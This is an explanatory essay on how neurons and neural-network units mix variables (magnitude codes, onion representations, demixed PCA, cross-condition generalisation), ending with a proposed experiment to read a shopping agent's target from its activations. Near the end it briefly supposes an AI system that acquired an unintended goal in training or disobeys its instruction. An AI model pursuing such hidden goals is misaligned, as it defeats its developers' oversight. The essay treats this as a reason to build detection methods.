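The human brain may contain similar neurons. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) reports recordings from 498 neurons in 15 people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. The patients listened to 47 minutes of spoken stories containing 7,346 words. The researchers used activations from GPT-2, an early language model, to represent each noun's meaning, and fitted a model that predicted each neuron's firing from those activations.

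They then identified 13 patterns of activity across the neurons and checked which words scored highest on each one. These words were closer in meaning than randomly chosen words for only one pattern, no closer than chance for eight, and significantly further apart for four. The nouns that single neurons preferred also tended to be more scattered in meaning than random nouns. One would expect the opposite from concept cells, the hippocampal neurons that earlier experiments found to respond to one person or thing. Yan and Hayden suggest that those experiments favoured concept cells because they presented a few items without any context.

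The neurons also showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. The researchers compared three models of each neuron. The first used only the word, the second added an effect of the preceding words, and the third let the preceding words change how the neuron responded to the word. The third model predicted firing best for nearly every amount of context they tried, and about a quarter of all the neurons seemed to carry no information under the other two.

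This work builds on an earlier 2026 study by Melissa Franch and colleagues, which found that words with similar meanings evoke similar patterns across hippocampal neurons. This relationship appeared only when the researchers measured meaning with a language model that takes context into account. It reversed with Word2Vec, an older method that gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. An abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, apparently of that study, also describes individual neurons that respond preferentially to several unrelated categories.

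Yan and Hayden argue that their results support the idea that the brain uses superposition. Their evidence for polysemantic neurons is reasonably good, but their evidence for superposition is weaker. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, and they counted neither in the hippocampus, which has millions of neurons. Neurons would also prefer words that seem unrelated if they mixed a modest number of features, with one neuron encoding x + y and another x − y, or if they tracked a concept nobody had tested.

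### Magnitude codes

The codes described so far encode features in the direction of the activity vector, whereas a magnitude code encodes a variable in the vector's length. Suppose two neurons fire at 30 and 40 spikes per second when a monkey first sees a photograph, and at 24 and 32 when it sees it again. The vector's length, √(r₁² + r₂²), falls from 50 to 40, but its direction stays the same because the rates are still in the ratio 3 to 4. A photograph of something else might produce rates of 40 and 30 on the first viewing and 32 and 24 on the second, which gives a different direction but the same two lengths.

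Hacker, Bohn and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representations of visual memory in inferotemporal cortex reveal a generalizable framework*, describe codes of this kind in four macaques. Each picture appeared twice, and the monkeys moved their eyes to report whether it was new or repeated. Overall firing was lower the second time. This reduction shrank as more pictures came in between, up to 64, so the magnitude of the response vector also indicated how recently the monkey had seen the picture. Pictures that people generally find memorable evoked stronger responses, but the category of the pictured object changed the vector's angle.

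The researchers also measured high-gamma activity, the strength of the field potential between 50 and 150 Hz, which reflects the combined firing of cells near the electrode. High-gamma activity tracked novelty, recency and memorability closely but category poorly. This makes sense because summing the activity of many neurons preserves an overall rise or fall in firing but loses the pattern across neurons. A decoder needed four to six times as many neurons as field-potential channels to distinguish new pictures from repeated ones with 75 per cent accuracy.

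Length is a single number, so it is as ambiguous as the firing rate of one mixed neuron. A memorable picture the monkey has seen before may evoke a response of the same length as a forgettable new one.

A probe that uses only direction can miss a magnitude code completely. Some researchers scale every vector to a length of one before fitting a decoder, or compare vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. Scaling turns both responses to the first photograph into (0.6, 0.8), which removes the information about novelty.

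An ordinary linear probe takes length into account, and it works well on firing rates because they are never negative. In the example, the two rates add up to 70 for either new photograph and 56 for either repeated one. But activations in a language model can be negative. Suppose the short vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the long ones are the same four multiplied by 2. Any weighted sum averages zero over each group, so no linear probe can separate them. The sum of the squared activations does separate them, because it is 1 for every short vector and 4 for every long one.

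Language models might use length in this way, although transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, which removes most of the information about length from the block's input. Length can still have an effect because the block adds its output to the original vector, and the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that in models with the standard form of rescaling, a vector's direction mostly determines which other tokens the attention blocks draw on, while its length affects how strongly the network processes the information it has. Vector length was also found to reflect a word's depth in the grammatical structure of the sentence. The paper presents this account as a working hypothesis, which may not apply to RMSNorm, a simpler form of rescaling that many recent language models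 use.

### Sequences stored at different magnitudes

The clearest magnitude code in an artificial network comes from a different architecture, the recurrent network. It reads a sequence one item at a time and updates its hidden state, a fixed-size list of activations, after each item. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. The hidden state had to contain the whole sequence by the time the network began its answer.

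The smallest networks stored every symbol in the same space but at different scales. To see how this works, take four symbols with the directions right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1), and let the scale be 1 for the first position, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third. The sequence "right, up, left" becomes

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (−1, 0) = (0.99, 0.1)

The largest component points right, so the first symbol is "right". Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (−0.01, 0.1), which points mainly up. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (−0.01, 0), which points left. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The GRU does this by taking each symbol it produces as its next input.

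No linear probe can decode the second symbol from this state. For sequences made only of "up" and "down", ignoring the third position, down-down gives a vertical activation of −1.1, down-up gives −0.9, up-down gives 0.9 and up-up gives 1.1. From lowest to highest activation, the second symbol is down, up, down, up, so no single threshold separates the two. When Csordás and colleagues tried to decode the whole sequence at once from networks with 64 units, both a linear probe and a small nonlinear network failed. A probe that decoded the symbols in order, removing each one before decoding the next, was about 98 per cent accurate.

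To find out whether the networks really used this code, the researchers edited the hidden state and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. An onion edit replaces one symbol with another at a given position:

new state = old state + scale for that position × (new symbol's direction − old symbol's direction)

In the example, changing "up" to "down" in the second position means adding 0.1 × (0, −2), which gives (0.99, −0.1). The researchers compared this with edits that assumed a separate set of directions for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The table shows the percentage of edits that worked.

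| Units in the network | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each pair | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion: same directions, different scales | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Using scale lets small networks store the same information in fewer directions. Storing 30 symbols in each of nine positions would take 270 separate directions, far more than 64 units can keep perpendicular, but 30 are enough if each position has a different scale. The same shortage of room produces superposition, but here it leads to a code that linear probes can't read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the result among the counterexamples to the claim that networks represent every feature as a direction.

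An onion representation is a poor way to store most information, because the network can only remove its layers in order. The larger networks had separate directions for each position, although onion edits also worked on them. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect large language models face similar pressure because they represent so many features in a relatively small residual stream.

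In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a recurrent network with 128 units per layer that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most common English words, one speech sound (phoneme) at a time. The first phoneme in a word changed the network's hidden state the most, and later phonemes changed it progressively less. The direction of the change also depended on position, with the same phoneme changing the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in almost perpendicular directions at distant ones.

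"Spiral" edits, which accounted for the rotation, worked better than onion edits. When the aim was to turn a real word into a made-up one, they succeeded 72 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for onion edits. The difference came mostly from the fourth phoneme onwards, where the scales are too small to tell apart easily. Edits based on separate directions for each position succeeded at most 17 per cent of the time.

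Momeni and colleagues then looked for the same geometry in recordings from 59 electrodes on the part of the human temporal cortex that processes speech. As people listened to sentences, the change in the response from one phoneme to the next became smaller along each word. Later phonemes are usually more predictable, but the decline also appeared when the researchers compared phonemes that were about equally predictable. The result is consistent with a magnitude code for position, but a population that simply became less responsive during a word would produce the same result. We also don't know whether the brain uses the information. The recordings measured high-gamma activity, which in Hacker and colleagues' experiments followed magnitude well and patterns poorly, so they were better suited to detecting shrinking than rotation. Each phoneme was also repeated too few times to test for rotation.

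A more flexible decoder might find codes that a linear probe misses, but its success can be misleading. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that searching for a variable with unrestricted nonlinear functions gave near-perfect results throughout the network's training, whereas the results with linear functions followed the network's own performance more closely. A decoder that succeeds whether or not the network can do the task may be doing the task itself. The probe that decoded the onion representation avoids this problem because its form came from a specific hypothesis, which the edits then tested.

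### Fast and slow signals across tokens

A standard transformer has no clock within one pass, but a unit's activations form a sequence over the tokens of a text. In principle, that sequence could carry a slow signal and a fast one at once. Suppose the activation at token t is

a_t = 3 + 2(−1)^t

which gives 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on. The average of any two neighbours is 3, and half the difference between them is 2. If the slow variable rises to 4 and the fast one falls to 1, the sequence becomes 3, 5, 3, 5. An activation of 5 occurs in both sequences, so a single token is ambiguous, but two neighbouring tokens are enough to recover both variables. This is frequency-division multiplexing in miniature, with tokens in place of milliseconds.

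Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, applied the same idea to BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in missing words. They took the activations of one unit over a text of N tokens and rewrote them as a sum of cosine waves. The weight on wave k is

f_k = Σ a_n cos[ (π/N)(n + ½)k ]

where n runs from 0 to N − 1. When k is zero, every cosine equals 1, so f₀ is just N times the average activation. Higher values of k correspond to faster changes from token to token. Setting some of the weights to zero and reversing the calculation produces a new sequence that contains only the chosen frequencies. Tamkin and colleagues did this for each of BERT's 768 dimensions in five frequency bands, and then trained probes on the filtered activations.

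The best band depended on the task. Probes for a word's part of speech did best with the fastest band, though not as well as with the unfiltered activations. Probes for the type of utterance in a conversation, such as an apology, did best with the middle band. Probes for the topic of a document did best with the slowest band, and much better than with the unfiltered activations. Filters that helped with one of these tasks generally did badly on the others.

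In another experiment, the researchers built the filters into BERT and trained it further, so that different units had to work in different bands. Topic accuracy was 51 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a version given the same extra training without the filters. Accuracy for parts of speech fell by only about one and a half percentage points.

These results show that fast and slow information can share the same set of activations and that a simple filter can largely separate them, but not that BERT itself separates them this way. Part of the improvement for topic could come from giving the probe more evidence, since a slow filter mixes in activations from the whole document while the unfiltered probe uses one token at a time.

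### Would a lasting target appear in the slow part?

A target that stays the same over hundreds of tokens seems a natural candidate for the slow band. Averaging can also make a weak signal visible. Suppose the target adds 0.5 to an activation at every token, while everything else makes that activation vary with a standard deviation of 5. At one token the target is lost in the variation. Over 400 tokens, if the variation is independent from one token to the next, the standard deviation of the average is 5/√400 = 0.25, half the size of the target's effect. (In real text neighbouring activations are related, so the gain would be smaller.)

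A transformer may not need to hold its target in its activations all the time. A recurrent network does, because its hidden state is its only memory of earlier input. A transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens, so it could retrieve an instruction only when it had to make a decision. If a unit had an activation of 10 at five decisions in a text of 500 tokens and zero elsewhere, its average would be only 0.1. A slow filter would almost erase this signal, though a probe at the right tokens would find it easily.

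The slow band also contains everything else that lasts, including the text's topic, language and style. A probe for "the model is trying to book a flight" might only detect that the text is about travel. To rule this out, a researcher would need texts in which the topic and the model's target vary independently. Even then, comparing texts may reveal nothing about a target that is a constant in the weights, like the fixed thermostat's.

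Tamkin and colleagues' result for topic is encouraging but only indirect evidence. Topic is a property of BERT's input text, and BERT doesn't choose a series of actions to reach an outcome, so the experiment couldn't have detected a target. The result is still a reason to try several timescales when looking for a target.

### Codes that are periodic in value

Some language models contain periodic codes that have nothing to do with changes over tokens. According to the *Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, transformers represent the days of the week on a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, two directions in activation space could carry

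cos(360° × d/7) and sin(360° × d/7)

where d is the day. This places Sunday next to Monday, as it should be. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites work by Levy and Geva (2025), who found a similar circle for each digit of a number, so that 9 is next to 0. Other researchers had used linear probes and concluded that models represent numbers along a line, but the digit circles suggest that the apparent line could be a by-product.

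A linear probe can read either coordinate of the circle, but it can't read the day as a number from 0 to 6, because any weighted sum of the two coordinates rises and falls over the week. To get the day, a decoder has to read both coordinates and then calculate the angle.

These codes repeat as the value increases, but a model can use one at a single, unchanging token, where a filter over tokens would find no rhythm. If the text counted up by one at each token, the code for the last digit would go round its circle every ten tokens, and the filter would detect it. That rhythm would come from the text, as the touch neurons' rhythm came from the vibrating probe.

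## Separating labelled variables and testing whether the readout generalises

An onion representation needs a decoder built for that one code. Many mixed codes are simpler, and a researcher who knows each variable's value on every trial can separate the variables with weighted sums. Neuroscientists have a standard method for finding these sums, demixed principal component analysis, and a way to test whether a readout still works under new conditions. Researchers can apply both methods to artificial networks with little change.

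### A goal and a stimulus in two units

Suppose an agent's goal g and the stimulus s in front of it are each either +1 or −1, and two units mix them:

r₁ = 2g + s and r₂ = g + 2s

| Goal | Stimulus | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ + r₂ | (2r₁ − r₂)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −6 | −1 |

The weighted sum in the last column equals the goal whatever the stimulus is. Swapping the two units gives (2r₂ − r₁)/3, which equals the stimulus. (Without noise, the sign of r₁ alone would also reveal the goal, but its size would still depend on the stimulus.)

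Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) would not find these sums, because it does not use the labels. It describes the activity efficiently by finding the direction along which it varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. In this example, the first component is proportional to r₁ + r₂ and accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. But r₁ + r₂ equals 3(g + s), which is zero whenever the goal and the stimulus differ, so we cannot use it to determine which one is positive. The second component, r₁ − r₂, equals g − s, so it also mixes the goal and the stimulus.

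### Average, decode, encode

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of PCA, called dPCA, that does use the labels. It begins by averaging over the stimulus to find the part of the activity that depends on the goal. The two rows with a positive goal average to (2, 1), and the two with a negative goal average to (−2, −1). Averaging over the goal gives the stimulus parts, (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Each row of the table is the sum of its goal part and its stimulus part. For example, (1, −1) is (2, 1) + (−1, −2).

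The method then fits two sets of weights for each part. A decoder D compresses the full activity into a single number or a few, and an encoder F expands these numbers back into a pattern across all the units. The best weights make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖X_g − F_g D_g X‖² + ‖X_s − F_s D_s X‖²

Here X is a table of activity with one row per unit and one column per trial. X_g is the same table with each column replaced by the average column across trials with the same goal, X_s is the equivalent for the stimulus, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. In the example, the decoder for the goal is (2/3, −1/3) and the encoder is (2, 1). The decoder turns every column of X into the correct g and the encoder turns g into g × (2, 1), so the loss is zero.

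PCA uses the same weights to compress and expand the data, and tries to reconstruct X itself. The separate decoder makes demixing possible. Changing the goal moves the activity along the direction (2, 1), but using those numbers as the decoder would give 2r₁ + r₂ = 5g + 4s. The correct decoder, (2, −1), is at right angles to the stimulus's direction, (1, 2), because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the stimulus doesn't affect its output.

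Real activity is noisy, and the decoder has to balance missing goal-related variation against letting in unrelated variation, including noise. Each term of the loss is the sum of these two errors. Balancing them is hardest when two variables have similar directions. If the units were r₁ = g + s and r₂ = g + 1.1s, the combination 11r₁ − 10r₂ would equal g exactly without noise, but independent noise in the units would be about 15 times as large in the readout. If the directions coincided, no linear decoder could separate the variables.

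A computer can find the best weights directly, without a trial-and-error search. It first fits an ordinary regression that predicts X_g from X:

A = X_g Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹

It then applies PCA to the predictions AX and keeps the leading directions, U. The encoder is F = U and the decoder is D = UᵀA. Kobak and colleagues also penalise large weights, and choose the strength of the penalty by checking how well the fit predicts trials they left out.

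Activity also changes over time during an experiment, so dPCA averages it separately at each time point for each value of the variable of interest. In an experiment with a stimulus and a decision, dPCA splits the activity into a condition-independent part that follows the same course in every condition, a stimulus part, a decision part, an interaction part that depends on the combination of stimulus and decision, and noise.

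### Regression axes

An older approach fits each neuron separately. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained macaques to judge either the motion or the colour of moving dots, depending on a cue. Their method, targeted dimensionality reduction, uses regression to predict each neuron's firing rate from the task variables. The coefficients for one variable across all the neurons give that variable's direction. The researcher then projects the directions onto the leading principal components to remove noise, picks the moment when each direction is strongest, and makes the directions perpendicular to one another.

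In the two-unit example, regression gives (2, 1) for the goal and (1, 2) for the stimulus. To make these directions perpendicular, we keep one and remove its overlap from the other. If we keep the goal's direction, the goal readout is still 5g + 4s, while the stimulus readout becomes 2r₂ − r₁ = 3s, which depends only on the stimulus. If we keep the stimulus's direction instead, the goal readout depends only on the goal, but the stimulus readout is still mixed. Kobak and colleagues had this problem with real data and chose the order for each dataset by seeing which worked best. The original method also gives only one direction per variable. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, later found that the prefrontal cortex encodes each variable along several directions, and that the code changes during a decision.

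Even so, Mante and colleagues used the regression method to find distinct directions for motion, colour and choice, according to *The geometry of cognition*, a review of these methods by Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026). The neurons represented the motion of the dots even when the monkey had to judge their colour, but only the relevant evidence built up along the direction for choice. A decoder for motion would therefore have succeeded in both tasks, although motion was meant to guide the decision in only one. As *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* notes, such methods rely on correlation, so, like a linear probe, they can't show that a representation drives behaviour.

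### What 832 neurons had in common

Kobak and colleagues applied dPCA to 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. There were 12 conditions, one for each combination of the first vibration's six possible frequencies, between 10 and 34 Hz, and the two possible decisions. Most of the neurons had been recorded in different sessions, so Kobak and colleagues combined the neurons' average responses.

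They measured demixing as the share of a component's variance that came from whichever of the four parts contributed most. The lowest possible score is 0.25, and a perfectly demixed component scores 1. Individual neurons averaged 0.55, the first 15 ordinary principal components 0.76, and the first 15 demixed components 0.98. The demixed components also captured almost as much of the total variance as the ordinary ones.

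Most of the activity rose and fell in the same way in all 12 conditions, whatever the frequency or decision. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues put this condition-independent share at about 90 per cent of the signal variance for these neurons in an earlier version of the work, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014). The published version gives a range of 65 to 90 per cent across four datasets from monkeys and rats. Kobak and colleagues suggest that part of this shared activity is a general increase in firing at certain stages of a trial, and speculate that attention or motivation may contribute.

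The monkeys presumably wanted their reward in all 12 conditions. Any activity that represented this lasting goal would therefore have been in the condition-independent part or in each neuron's overall average, which dPCA subtracts as its first step.

The direction that carried the first vibration's frequency also changed during the trial. The 2014 version describes three stimulus components, active during the first vibration, the delay and the second vibration. The published version reports, more cautiously, that the representation rotated during the delay, leaving the directions at the two vibrations different but far from perpendicular. A decoder fitted during the first vibration would therefore probably lose accuracy by the second without failing completely.

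Kobak and colleagues compared 277 pairs of directions for different variables across the four datasets. Most pairs were close to perpendicular, but 38 deviated significantly. As Bayones and colleagues point out, PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, but dPCA does not force directions for different variables to be, so their being nearly perpendicular is a finding about the brain.

### The labels decide what the parts mean

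In one of the other datasets, rats smelled an odour and then went to a water port on the left or right. They received water only if they chose the port linked to that odour. The labels were the odour and the choice, and whether the rat was right depended on the combination. Activity related to reward therefore appeared in the interaction part, where it was stronger than the activity for either odour or choice. Some of it began before the water arrived. A researcher who dismissed interactions as a nuisance would have discarded the signal most closely related to the rats' goal.

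Labels can also hide a confound. The monkey analysis used only correct trials, according to the 2014 version, so the decision always matched the true order of the frequencies. The "decision" component could therefore reflect either the monkey's choice or the comparison between the two vibrations. Separating these would require the trials on which the monkeys made mistakes, but those were only 6 per cent of the total.

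The method also requires discrete variables and data for every combination of their values. Kobak and colleagues needed at least about 100 neurons to demix three variables (time, stimulus and decision) satisfactorily. They expect to need more neurons for more variables, because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially.

### Testing a readout under new conditions

Researchers normally test a decoder on held-out trials. If these come from the same conditions as the training trials, a high score does not show that the decoder would work in other conditions. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) applied a harder test to recordings from monkeys by holding out whole conditions. The decoder's accuracy on the held-out conditions is called cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). preLights' *the geometry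 of abstraction in hippocampus and pre frontal cortex* describes how researchers could train a context decoder on two rewarded pictures, one from each context, and test it on two unrewarded ones.

To see what the test can reveal, take a unit that computes the product of the goal and the stimulus:

r₃ = g × s

This equals g when s is +1 and −g when s is −1. Like the fruit decoder trained only after banana breath, a decoder for the goal trained only at s = +1 is always wrong at s = −1. Its CCGP is zero, although it would score perfectly on held-out trials with s = +1. The unit has only nonlinear mixed selectivity. Its activation averaged over the stimulus is zero for both goals, so dPCA would assign all its activity to the interaction and none to the goal.

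*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports such a reversal in people playing a game with prey on a screen. A decoder learned to tell from hippocampal activity whether the player's own position was on the left or the right. It was correct 73 per cent of the time when applied to the position of the prey the player had chosen, but only 32 per cent of the time for the unchosen prey, which is reliably below chance. The neurons still encoded the unchosen prey's position, but along a direction opposite to the one the decoder had learned.

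A score near chance is harder to interpret. Suppose we train a decoder for the two linear units only on trials with s = +1, where the activity is (3, 3) for the positive goal and (−1, 1) for the negative one. The natural boundary is a line halfway between these points, at right angles to the line that joins them, so the decoder classifies the goal as positive if 2r₁ + r₂ exceeds 4. At s = −1 this sum is 1 for the positive goal and −9 for the negative one, so the decoder always answers "negative" and is right half the time. The readout we met earlier works for both stimuli. The decoder missed it because the stimulus never varied during training, so the data contained no information about how the stimulus changes the activity.

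### The parallelism score

A second measure asks directly whether a variable moves the activity in the same direction under different conditions. At s = +1, changing the goal from negative to positive moves the two linear units from (−1, 1) to (3, 3), a change of (4, 2). At s = −1 it moves them from (−3, −3) to (1, −1), which is also a change of (4, 2). The parallelism score is the average cosine of the angles between such changes:

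cos θ = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where v and w are the changes under two conditions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The linear pair scores 1 and the product unit scores −1.

So the linear pair has a perfect parallelism score even though the decoder trained on one stimulus did no better than chance on the other. The two measures differ because the parallelism score depends only on the direction of each change, while CCGP also depends on noise, how far apart the conditions are, and which conditions the decoder was trained on. A good case for a general code therefore needs both measures.

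### Language models that notice a reversed rule

Demixing works on the vectors that language models produce, at least in simple cases. In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people to tell the story of Cinderella and to describe a daily routine. They used a language model to turn each statement into a vector of 1,536 numbers, then used dPCA to separate progress through the narrative from the difference between the two topics. The progress component generalised modestly to unrelated short stories from outside the data used for the demixing, distinguishing their beginnings from their endings with 62.9 per cent accuracy. The topic component's accuracy was 53.8 per cent, not significantly better than guessing.

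*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied both CCGP and the parallelism score to the internal activations of language models. The task follows an experiment by Courellis and colleagues on the human hippocampus. In each session a model sees four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq", one at a time, and has to answer "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, depending on the word, and a wrong one earns nothing. There are two hidden contexts, which switch without warning, and each switch reverses the correct answer for every word.

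The first answer after a switch is usually wrong, because nothing has yet shown that the rule has changed. The test is the next new word, which a model that learns each word separately will also get wrong, while a model that has inferred the switch will reverse its answer. Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on this test was significantly above chance. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and left out sessions in which the model had not learned the rule before a switch. Inference appeared in 16.2 per cent of sessions. The rate was higher in larger models, and higher still in people.

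To study the geometry, Zeng and Wang took activations from the intermediate layers at the token just before the answer. The two contexts, two answers and two rewards make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. One of these divisions separates the contexts, another separates the answers, and most have no simple meaning and serve as a comparison. For each division, they trained a linear decoder on three conditions from each group, tested it on the remaining pair, and averaged the results over all 16 possible pairs.

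For the parallelism score, they matched each condition on one side with one on the other and compared the four resulting changes. Of the 24 possible matchings, they kept the one with the highest score. Because this raises the score even when there is no structure, they compared the results with scores from scrambled activations. They also scaled every activation vector to length one, which would have removed any magnitude code.

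The table shows the average results for context. An accuracy of 0.5 is chance for the first two measures.

| Measure | Before the word: no inference | Before the word: inference | After the word: no inference | After the word: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| CCGP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Parallelism score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

All three measures were higher in sessions with inference. The largest differences in decoding appeared after the word, in the top third of the layers, where ordinary accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.88 and CCGP rose by 0.155. In the middle third, ordinary decoding hardly changed. However, decoders could read the identity of the word almost perfectly in every part of the network, in both contexts, whether or not the model showed inference.

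Before the word appeared, a decoder could read the context with an accuracy of 0.88 under conditions it had not been trained on, even in sessions without inference. A readable and general code for context was therefore not enough for the model to use context well. However, the code may have been weaker just after a switch, because the analysis covered correct answers throughout each session and the preceding lines of text usually reveal the context. Once the word appeared, context became harder to read, apparently because the model had mixed it with the word and the coming answer. When Zeng and Wang removed the directions for the word, the answer and the reward, the geometry of context partly recovered.

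Larger models showed inference more often and had contexts that were easier to decode, so some of the difference between sessions with and without inference may simply be a difference between models. A comparison within the sessions that showed inference is more reassuring, as the geometry of context was less regular on trials where the model answered wrongly.

### Changing the geometry

In the first of two interventions, Zeng and Wang trained the models further on text from the task, with new made-up words and new sequences of trials. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent. CCGP for context rose from 0.59 to 0.67 and the parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64, although the training rewarded neither. This shows that learning the task produces a more regular geometry, but the geometry could be a by-product of whatever made the models better at the task.

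The other intervention worked in the opposite direction. This time the models received no training in predicting the text. The only training signal was a loss that became smaller as the changes for context, answer and reward became more parallel across conditions. Inference appeared in 43.2 per cent of sessions, and accuracy on the first test after a switch rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The effect depended on which layers the researchers trained:

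| Layers trained | Gain in accuracy on the first test |
|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Middle third | 0.17 |
| Upper third | 0.21 |
| All | 0.18 |

This is better evidence that the geometry helps the models infer the switch. But the loss used the true context of every trial, so it also gave the models information about the hidden variable. The lower layers are a partial control, since training them with the same labels helped little. A more direct control would be a loss that made the context easier to decode without making its directions parallel.

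Even if the geometry matters, context in this task is a fact about the environment that the model has to work out, not an outcome it is trying to bring about. In Chalmers's terms, it is closer to a belief than a goal. The models were also not quite acting, because the text recording each trial always gave the correct answer, whatever the model had chosen. The study shows that these measures work on language models and give some information about how well the models use a hidden variable, but not that a target would have the same kind of code.

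### A design for reading a target

A researcher could use the same tools in an experiment on targets. For example, an AI agent might buy things for customers, with either the lowest price or the fastest delivery as its target for each customer. The researcher would need to vary the target separately from everything else that a decoder might detect.

Context is one such variable. The agent could shop for groceries, furniture, books or spare parts, and each target should occur equally often in all four contexts.

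The wording is harder to separate from the target, because an instruction to find the lowest price normally contains the words "lowest price", and a probe could succeed by detecting them. One solution is to define two policies, A and B, in every instruction and then name one of them. In half of the instructions, policy A means the lowest price and policy B the fastest delivery, and in the other half the meanings are swapped. Every word then occurs equally often with both targets. The target depends on the combination of the definitions and the letter, just as the reward depended on the combination of the rats' odour and choice. No weighted sum of word counts can reveal the target, so a linear probe that succeeds must be using something the model has computed.

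The target also needs to be separated from the next action. If the agent always picks a different product under each target, the probe may be reading the choice of product. In some cases, the cheapest product should therefore also be the fastest to arrive, so that both targets lead to the same purchase. A readout of the target should still differ between the two targets in these cases. The position of the chosen product in the list should also vary.

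With two targets, four contexts and two letters, there are 16 conditions. The researcher records activations at a fixed point, such as the last token before each purchase, and splits them as dPCA does:

activity = overall mean + target part + context part + wording part + interactions + noise

The target part is the average activation for one target over all contexts and letters, minus the overall mean. The researcher fits the decoder and encoder on three of the contexts, tests the decoder on the fourth, and repeats this until each context has been held out. The averages and the choice of layer and token must also come from the three training contexts alone. If accuracy is high in both the familiar contexts and the held-out one, the model represents the target similarly across them. If it is high only in the familiar contexts, the model may use a different code in each. If it falls far below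 chance in the held-out context, the code has reversed there. If it is at chance everywhere, the target may be represented at other tokens, in other layers, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

Some of this is easier in a model than in an animal, because a researcher can record all of the model's units at once, supply every combination of conditions, and run each as often as necessary. But a layer has thousands of units, so a decoder fitted to a few hundred runs can find patterns that exist only by chance. Each extra variable also multiplies the number of conditions to run.

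*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* describes an experiment that used part of this design. Animals ran through a maze with one arrangement of goals, then another, then the first again. The researchers used dPCA to separate the arrangement of goals from the animal's position. Returning to the first arrangement helps rule out slow drift in the recordings, which would not reverse when the goals did. The researchers also excluded the first three cycles after each change, when the animals might still have been unsure of the new goals. A test on an AI agent could likewise change the target and then change it back.

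The design needs a label for the agent's target on every run. The instruction is an imperfect label because the agent may misunderstand or ignore it. When the cheapest and fastest products differ, the researcher can use the agent's purchases to check which target it was pursuing. Runs in which the agent disobeys are worth keeping because they separate the instruction from the target, as the monkeys' mistakes could have separated the choice from the comparison. If the readout matches the purchases rather than the instruction in these runs, it is more likely to be reading the target, although a single odd purchase could be a slip.

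It also requires control over the target. An experimenter can assign a target to a shopping agent, but a system may have acquired an unintended one during training. Its developers would have no label for that target and no way to switch it on and off.

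## Searching for a target that nobody has labelled

Demixed PCA and linear probes find only the variables that someone has thought to label. A researcher could train probes for a thousand suspected targets and still miss the one that an AI system acquired by accident. Neuroscientists face a milder form of this problem. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* notes that its supervised analyses needed an informed guess about which skills a monkey was using at each moment.

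Without labels, a method has to rely on assumptions about the form of the signals. A common one is sparsity, which means that each signal is absent most of the time.

### Signals that take turns

*Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity* (Zimnik, An and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026) introduces sparse component analysis (SCA). SCA assumes that the separate processes in a brain area are active at partly different times and move the population's activity in perpendicular directions. For example, when a monkey prepares to reach and then reaches, most neurons in its motor cortex fire during both stages, but the two stages may still move the population's activity in different directions.

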